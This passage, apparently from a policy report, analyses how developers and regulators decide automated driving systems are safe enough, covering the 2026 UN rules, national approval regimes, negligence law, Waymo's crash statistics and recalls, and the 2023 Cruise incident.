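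Companies may use the same figures to excuse risk, since they earn money from every kilometre the system drives. In the example, the system that does all the driving has 55 crashes against 200 for human drivers, so it passes a test of positive risk balance by a wide margin, even though it is worse than they are on 5% of the driving. A company could call restricting it an overreaction. Comparing the system with human drivers on each type of road, instead of on the total, removes that excuse, because the developers must then either improve the system on that 5% or stop it from driving there.

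Availability is a fair basis for choosing between measures that both meet the acceptance criterion. In Werling and colleagues' stopped-vehicle example, the developers rejected a lower top speed on this basis and instead limited the difference in speed to neighbouring traffic. Lost availability can also count as part of the sacrifice under ALARP. But availability should not justify raising the criterion itself, or offset a known danger to people who get nothing from the service. A company that keeps a dangerous stretch of road in its ODD should have to show, with data on how its passengers travel when the service is off, that removing it would cause more crashes. Such data could be collected now, during Waymo's pause.

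## Who decides that enough has been done?

In most countries, the developer of an automated driving system (ADS) is the first to decide whether enough has been done. The developer sets the acceptance criteria, gathers the evidence and writes the argument that the evidence meets them. The law determines whether someone outside the company examines that argument before the vehicles carry the public, or only after a crash or a complaint.

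### The decision inside a company

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats a developer's decision to approve a new software release as an assessment of the residual risk of deploying it. Each candidate release goes through a readiness review against criteria that include hazards in the system's design, cybersecurity, collision-avoidance tests, the crash risk predicted by simulations, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The company itself then approves or rejects the release.

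Some of the criteria apply to aggregate statistics and others to single events. Suppose a new release lowers the predicted rate of injury crashes from 0.8 to 0.6 per million miles, but in one simulated drive it passes a school bus that has its stop sign out. The event barely changes the rate, so the statistics still support release. An engineer who studies the event may find that the software misses the sign whenever a van hides part of the bus.

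Relying on single events would also mislead the reviewers. Any fleet that drives far enough produces alarming recordings, and reviewers cannot tell from one recording whether the new release is worse than the old one. A company that blocked every release after a frightening event might keep a more dangerous older version on the road.

Favaro and colleagues intend the criteria to suit any ADS, but caution that the procedure also depends on a company's safety management and culture. The procedure is also limited as a safeguard for the public because the company that sets the thresholds and interprets the events loses money when it delays a release.

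### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Because countries belong to two different treaties, the rules take the form of two instruments, which share a technical basis. The table draws on Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

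| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| **Members include** | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| **Legal effect** | Binding on countries that apply it | A template that each country may write into its own law |
| **Who reviews the safety case** | The authority that approves vehicle types | An assessor that the country designates |

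Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one fifth of those members object.

Both instruments require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors check the system periodically. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities.

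The central document is the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, says the safety case must show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk and that any residual risk is below the threshold of unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. If it does not convince the authorities, they may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

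The rules also require the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The hypothetical highway system would fail this test, although it is safer than the average driver.

Under Regulation No. 185, a national authority's decision also affects roads in other countries, because countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that simply receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval from the least demanding authority, and the other countries would depend on that authority's judgement.

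### How much evidence is sufficient?

Neither the threshold for unreasonable risk nor the human benchmark has a numerical value. Sidley points out that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. It states some duties in absolute terms, for example that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No system could guarantee that if the duty were read literally, and the draft also allows for some residual risk.

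The industry's main complaint is that manufacturers could face a testing obligation with no defined end. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but objected that the draft gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Manufacturers have to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough.

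ISO addressed this difficulty in 2019 with its "acceptable level of effort". The UN rules instead have an authority judge whether the evidence is sufficient. That is reasonable for systems as different as a motorway pilot and a slow shuttle, but two authorities may judge the same evidence differently.

A guidance document is meant to reduce such differences. The version of 13 November 2026 went to the forum's session that month. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes it as explaining what evidence manufacturers should provide and how authorities should apply the rules. The forum may adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 should already be in force by then.

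Proposals from the drafting of the guidance show how much discretion manufacturers may keep:

- On the human benchmark, one proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers explain how they apply it. They may model a reference driver or define good driving behaviour, and authorities should not presume that either approach is better.
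- On problems after release, SAE International proposed that a performance issue counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows one (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). An authority could then not demand action merely because the system had lost some of its ability to detect objects.
- On corrections, the European Commission and its science service, the JRC, proposed that decisions about what to address should rest on an overall assessment of the consequences and of the impact of making the change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists this proposal under 31 May 2026.

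The last proposal would bring something like effort back into the decision, because the impact of a change can include its cost. The impact can also include new hazards, which are a better reason for leaving a small fault alone. An authority would need to ask the manufacturer which of the two it means.

The rules also address overly cautious driving. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, notes that the draft requires an ADS to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic flow. A manufacturer therefore can't meet its duties with a car that stops in the lane whenever its sensors disagree. But "unreasonable" again leaves open how much disruption is allowed. Regulators are also still working out what should happen around such stops. A British paper in GlobalAutoRegs' list, dated September 2026, raises questions about how to assess the risk of a minimal risk condition and whether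 the car should then deactivate the automated function.

### Who checks in different countries

The new UN rules join several older ones and a number of national laws, which divide the decision in different ways:

| Rules | Who sets the limit | Who checks before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Regulation 2022/1426** | The manufacturer | A national approval authority | In force |
| **UN Regulation No. 157 (lane keeping)** | Partly the regulation itself | A national approval authority | In force |
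| **German ordinance on autonomous vehicles** | The manufacturer, with ISO 21448 as the state of the art | A federal authority for the vehicle, a state authority for the area | In force |
| **UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024** | The government, through safety principles | The government | Passed; full regime planned for the second half of 2027 |
| **China's standard GB 44721** | The government | The government | Awaiting approval in June 2026 |
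| **United States, federal law** | The manufacturer | Nobody | Voluntary guidance under revision |

Under the EU regulation, the approval authority can reject the acceptance criterion a manufacturer has chosen. No figure in the regulation settles the dispute, so the authority then has to argue about the risk itself.

Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, is more specific. The original text, available on the legal research site Lexploria, includes a table of minimum following distances. At 60 km/h the car must stay 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front, which an inspector can measure on a test track. For conditions the text does not specify, the standard is what a competent and careful human driver could do. Regulators could write exact rules for following another car in a lane, but hardly for every situation on a city street.

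Germany splits the decision between two levels of government. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the state where it will drive approves the operating area. This lets officials who know a junction or a school route object to including it. Compliance with ISO 21448 helps a manufacturer show the authority that its method is sound, but the standard does not specify how much risk the authority should accept.

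The British Act gives the government the largest role in defining what is safe. The transport secretary must publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. A system needs government authorisation before it counts as self-driving. The company behind it commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false safety information. If an honest safety case turns out to be wrong, the authorities use other measures, such as suspending the authorisation.

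Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that China's mandatory national standard sets more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 than the global regulation and adds uniform test scenarios. The industry ministry had finished the draft by late June 2026 and was seeking approval for it. Uniform scenarios make systems comparable and give developers a clear minimum. However, developers can tune a system to pass them, so passing is weak evidence that the system can handle hazards nobody has listed.

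In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard covers how an ADS drives. The law requires these standards to be objective. According to the Alliance, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards do not yet exist. The agency relies on its power to investigate defects and require recalls.

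The American test is also "unreasonable risk", but the burden of proof is on the agency, which has to show that sold vehicles already in traffic have a defect, whereas in Europe the manufacturer has to convince an authority before the sale. States fill part of the gap with permits. California, for example, allowed Waymo to carry passengers on its freeways and then, in November 2026, barred the company's driverless cars from them.

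The global regulation will not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 treaty are expected to begin a domestic process and must give written notice if they cannot adopt the text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the regulation into federal rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is taking comments until July 31, 2027.

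These laws use similar words for different things. A system can be free from unreasonable risk by its manufacturer's own criterion and still be more dangerous than a careful driver, and even a "minimal risk condition" can be dangerous on a motorway. Nolte, Salem and colleagues also found the notions of safety and risk unclear when they reviewed regulation for automated driving in 2025. Legislators could avoid much of the confusion by stating whether each duty concerns the remaining risk, the behaviour of the vehicle or the quality of the evidence.

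### What courts ask after a crash

A court may look at the decision again if someone is hurt. In negligence cases, the question is whether the company took reasonable care. The best-known formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution although

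B < P · L

In the invented highway system, the radar would prevent a death valued at €4 million. Leaving it out is negligent if fitting it to the whole fleet costs €3 million, but not if that costs €8 million. ALARP would require the radar at either price.

The formula can also be applied to the search for unknown hazards. In the earlier example with many rare causes of unnecessary braking, another 10,000 hours of test driving would reveal about one new cause. Fixing it would prevent ten unnecessary brakings over the fleet's lifetime and so save 0.001 lives, worth €4,000. At €50 an hour, the driving would cost €500,000.

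The answer changes if the search might find something worse. A 1-in-80 chance of discovering a flaw that would kill ten people saves an expected 0.125 lives, worth €500,000, which equals the cost of the driving. Developers seldom know such a chance even roughly, so the formula works better for judging a decision to omit a radar than a decision to stop searching.

Juries rarely calculate in this way. They judge what a careful company would have done, and by then everyone knows which hazard caused the crash. An open calculation can also count against the company. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that managers had left out inexpensive protection for the Pinto's fuel tank to save money. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

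That gives companies a reason not to write down how much risk they accept, even though a good safety case requires them to. The Alliance worries that safety cases and incident reports would create an extensive record for lawyers to search, and it asks for protection against courts treating internal analyses as admissions. Full secrecy would deprive injured people of the best evidence of what the company knew. A narrower, fairer rule would let the court see the analysis but not treat an estimate of expected deaths as proof of fault in itself, since every honest estimate is above zero.

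Complying with a standard helps a company in court but seldom decides the case. US federal law states that meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, and courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care that other evidence can outweigh. Following industry practice is not conclusive either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges were lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court, in another opinion by Hand, held that a whole industry can fall short of the care required.

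The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. This exemption will rarely help the developer of an ADS, because Regulation No. 185 leaves the design and the acceptance criteria largely to the manufacturer.

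### Independent review or the developer's own judgement?

One argument for independent review is that developers have an interest in releasing their systems. Consumer Reports warns that without such review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". A developer makes hundreds of judgements about benchmarks, confidence levels and the similarity of old and new software. Each may be defensible, but if all lean slightly towards release, the overall assessment can be badly wrong, and colleagues working to the same deadline may not notice.

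Buyers cannot decide whether enough has been done, because they do not bear all the risk. *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from IATSS in Japan, gives an example of two companies whose vehicles are involved in 94 deaths per company. Company A's deaths are 10 people inside its vehicles and 84 outside, while Company B's are 1 inside and 93 outside. Many buyers would choose Company B, even though more people outside its vehicles die. Pedestrians have no say in that purchase, so a regulator has to represent them.

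Public opinion also matters, because the definition of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral views. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones. The survey does not support developers setting a lower standard for themselves, but it is a weak guide to the exact limit because it did not ask people to weigh stricter rules against the deaths a delay might cause.

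The industry's reply is largely practical. The Alliance maintains that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft rules would require. The draft sets no time limit for reviews and no procedure for appeals. It also does not specify what qualifications an independent reviewer needs, whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, or who is responsible if a crash follows an approval. Heavy documentation could also slow the frequent software updates that developers use to remove hazards.

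Some of these points are strong. The developer's engineers know the system far better than any inspector, and a six-month review could keep a known fault on the road. Outside approval can also create false confidence. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the approval work on the 737 MAX, and approved the aircraft without understanding how its flight control software could behave. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

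But a lack of capacity is a reason to train reviewers, and regulators can add the missing deadlines and qualifications. The UN has set up a workshop on applying the new rules, chaired by Canada, France and Japan. Its secretaries come from the carmakers' international association and the German inspection companies' association, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both associations know the practice well but have a commercial interest in the result, so the governments chairing the workshop will have to represent road users.

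Reviewers do not need to repeat the developer's work and could concentrate on the choices that most affect the result, such as which drivers serve as the benchmark, what confidence level the tests use, and whether the validation data were really new. The developer should settle these choices, and reviewers should approve them, before the results show which choices would let the system pass.

Updates need a lighter procedure. A developer could release a small correction after its own review if the authority has already approved limits for such changes. Retraining a network or adding a new type of road would require another outside review. An urgent correction could go to a few vehicles immediately, while the rest of the fleet stays off the affected roads until the review is complete.

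## What do vehicles in service show about the decision?

Developers release an ADS based on a prediction of how often it will hurt people. The field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires can show that the prediction was wrong, and the developers may then have to reconsider the risk they accepted.

Crashes alone are a poor signal of risk, because a car can make the same dangerous mistake many times before it hurts anyone. In autumn 2025, Waymo's engineers noticed that their robotaxis were passing stopped school buses more often than before. In April 2026, one empty car drove into floodwater, and the company acted the same day. Outsiders also notice problems. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, NHTSA opened its investigation of the school bus problem because of a media report. An Atlanta television station had shown a Waymo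 car driving around a bus.

The operator can update the software, restrict where the cars drive, or withdraw them. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews events and can order an urgent update or a restriction. A Safety Board then decides whether to file a recall with NHTSA. Such a recall is a formal notice of a defect and does not require the cars to go back to a workshop.

Restrictions are usually faster than updates, since engineers can block a road on the map within hours but need days or weeks to write, test and distribute new software. Every option is easier for Waymo because it owns its whole fleet, whereas a manufacturer that has sold 100,000 cars can't withdraw the function without taking away something its customers paid for.

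### Waymo's crash record

On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. These counts follow from the published rates and differences:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
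|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any injury** | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| **An airbag in any vehicle** | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| **Serious injury or death** | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's own counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates. Chance cannot plausibly explain reductions this large. Waymo's cars were also in fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (7, compared with 93 expected at human rates) and cyclists (9, compared with 65).

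Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires ADS operators to file. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official mileage from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

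Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as either driver. Comparing it with the figure of one crash per 200 miles would make its rate look twice as high as a human driver's.

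Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed journals. The latest of these studies, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The current figures cover almost five times that distance.

The benefit varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Possible causes are that robotaxis brake or stop where the driver behind does not expect it, and that even a perfect driver cannot prevent someone from running into the back of the car. The published totals do not separate the two, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of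 fault.

Waymo describes the data as a post-release check on its safety case. Outsiders cannot repeat that check because the published comparison is with human drivers, not with the crash rates Waymo predicted.

### How far the comparison holds

The American insurance institute's independent study, reported by TechSpot, covered about 50 million miles and found that Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. This supports Waymo's finding that its vehicles crash less, but the reduction is smaller than the 82% Waymo reports for injury crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, where Waymo's own figures show an 84% reduction.

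Part of the gap probably comes from what each side counts. The institute's rate for Waymo, 1.28 crashes per million miles, is almost twice Waymo's injury rate of 0.67, so it evidently includes crashes that hurt nobody. Waymo's cars may be much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor crashes.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers. If the true human rate there were half as high, the overall reduction would shrink from 82% to about 75%.

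Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The data do differ, because operators must report any contact that causes damage, while most human crashes enter the statistics only if the police file a report. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing only injury crashes avoids much of this problem. Even without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%.

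Other objections are harder to settle:

- The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody records how far sober drivers travel, so it cannot calculate their rate. The answer could change the verdict. If careful drivers have a third of the average rate, they would have had 341 injury crashes and Waymo still does much better. If they have a sixth, as in the invented highway example, they would have had 171, slightly fewer than Waymo.
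- Human drivers use older cars on average. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, over 25 million miles, suggests that this explains little. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.
- Some of the robotaxis are empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. But an airbag fires whether or not the car is occupied, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.
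- Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but it matters more if robotaxis stop in odd places more often.
- The "serious injury or death" figure depends on police reports. Waymo lists a case as unknown if it cannot obtain the report in time, so the count of three may be too low.

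None of these objections is likely to remove the advantage over the average driver on city streets, but they make the exact percentage uncertain. The comparison with careful drivers remains unsettled, and the record does not cover freeways or snow.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Road traffic in the United States kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so over Waymo's distance one would expect about 3.3 deaths at the human rate. The table shows what different numbers of deaths could establish:

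| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate | 95% upper limit on the true rate, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4% | 1.1 |
| **1** | 16% | 1.7 |
| **2** | 37% | 2.3 |

Over Waymo's total mileage, a record with no deaths would only just rule out the death rate of human drivers. It could not show that the cars were twice as safe, and a system that was twice as safe would have only a 20% chance of driving that far without a death. Such a system would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles, six times Waymo's total, to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer than human drivers.

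Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The robotaxi did not cause the crash, but the death is included in any count that ignores fault.

The human figure is also only a rough guide. It covers all American roads, while Waymo's record covers city streets, and it counts each death once, although many fatal crashes involve two vehicles. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average, human drivers would be in about 5 such crashes over this distance.

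The much lower rate of serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths will fall too. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Humans caused all of these crashes, so the method cannot reveal deaths from mistakes that only a robotaxi would make. A car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill several road workers without any earlier injuries as a warning. The eleven entries into closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026 hurt nobody, so they would not add to the injury figures.

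### Hazards found after release

Recalls record hazards that did not always lead to harm. In principle, each hazard was unknown at release, known and accepted, or known but misjudged. These eight recalls by Waymo include examples that fit each description:

| Recall | Scenario | First reported event | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2024** | Pickup truck towed backwards at an angle | December 11, 2023 | New software in all cars after 32 days |
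| **June 2024** | Utility pole in an alley | May 21, 2024 | New software and map after 16 days |
| **May 2025** | Chains and gates across the road | December 2022 | New software after two years |
| **December 2025** | School bus with its stop arm out | September 22, 2025 | New software after 56 days, effect in doubt |
| **May 2026** | Flooded road with a higher speed limit | April 20, 2026 | Restriction the same day, final remedy still in development in May |
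| **June 2026** | Freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | New software after 79 days, similar events from October |
| **November 2026** | Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Freeway driving stopped, no fix by the end of November |
| **November 2026** | Officer directing traffic | Date not reported | Update completed November 6 |

The collisions with a towed pickup come closest to an unknown hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo reports that its software wrongly predicted the movement of a towed pickup that stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. Waymo called this towing configuration exceptionally rare, but because every car runs the same software, one such vehicle can cause several collisions.

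According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide for the collision with the utility pole to happen. The pole stood within the road where the map showed no hard edge, the software had rated it as unlikely to cause damage, it lay in the car's path, and nothing else nearby made the car keep away. A combination like this is easy to miss, but the cause was partly a departure from the design, since part of the remedy was to make the map meet Waymo's own specifications.

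Waymo continued to operate its cars after learning that they could hit chains and gates. It says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that its internal processes had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. NHTSA cited 7 collisions, and Waymo reported 9 more. None caused an injury, which may be why Waymo kept the cars in service while it updated their software, a process it completed in December 2024. Waymo seems to have accepted a known risk for a time, but the public record does not show whether or when anyone formally decided to do so.

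NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus hazard to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and drive it past the bus. Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring and corrected the software in November. Its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall.

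The correction may not have been enough. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the date when Waymo said all its cars had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The later incidents could have the same cause as the earlier ones or a different one that the first had hidden. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it doesn't include the total number of school bus encounters needed to calculate a rate.

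The car in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) detected water on a flooded road and slowed down, but it misjudged the hazard and drove on, although the road was impassable. Waymo responded by excluding "additional" conditions in which fast roads might flood. The word "additional" suggests that Waymo had already restricted driving for this reason and had underestimated how much restriction was needed.

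Construction zones are an obvious hazard for any car, so Waymo almost certainly knew about them when it opened its freeway service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases, on three days, in which Waymo cars entered these zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Near San Francisco, seven drove between cones because the software either did not recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In June, Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, changed its priorities, made the cars slow down near suspected zones and gave remote staff more ways to help.

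Waymo then judged the cars ready for freeways again, but this proved wrong. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated the software again on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. Cars entered closed lanes 13 times in 38 days in spring and 11 times in 40 days in autumn. The June remedy may still have lowered the rate per mile if the cars drove much further on freeways in autumn, but Waymo has not published the mileage.

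In the last case, a car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Developers know that officers direct traffic, but it is not publicly known whether Waymo had tested what happens when an officer disappears from view. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

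Companies could remove much of this doubt by publishing, with each recall, their safety case's entry for that hazard as it stood before the first event. An entry that rated the hazard as rare would suggest that the company misjudged the risk, and a missing entry would suggest that it did not know of the hazard. NHTSA could require this without asking for the whole safety case.

### Cruise, October 2023

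Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, withdrew its fleet after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes because it clears the road. The rule's designers had not allowed adequately for a person under the car, and the public record does not show whether they had overlooked the possibility or considered it too unlikely.

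Cruise later estimated that, without a software change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of such a collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could not have relied on driving to find the hazard. A hazard analysis of what might lie under the car after a collision could have found it with much less effort.

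Cruise corrected the software in all 950 cars within weeks, but California had already suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. In 2024, it admitted to giving federal investigators a false crash report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.
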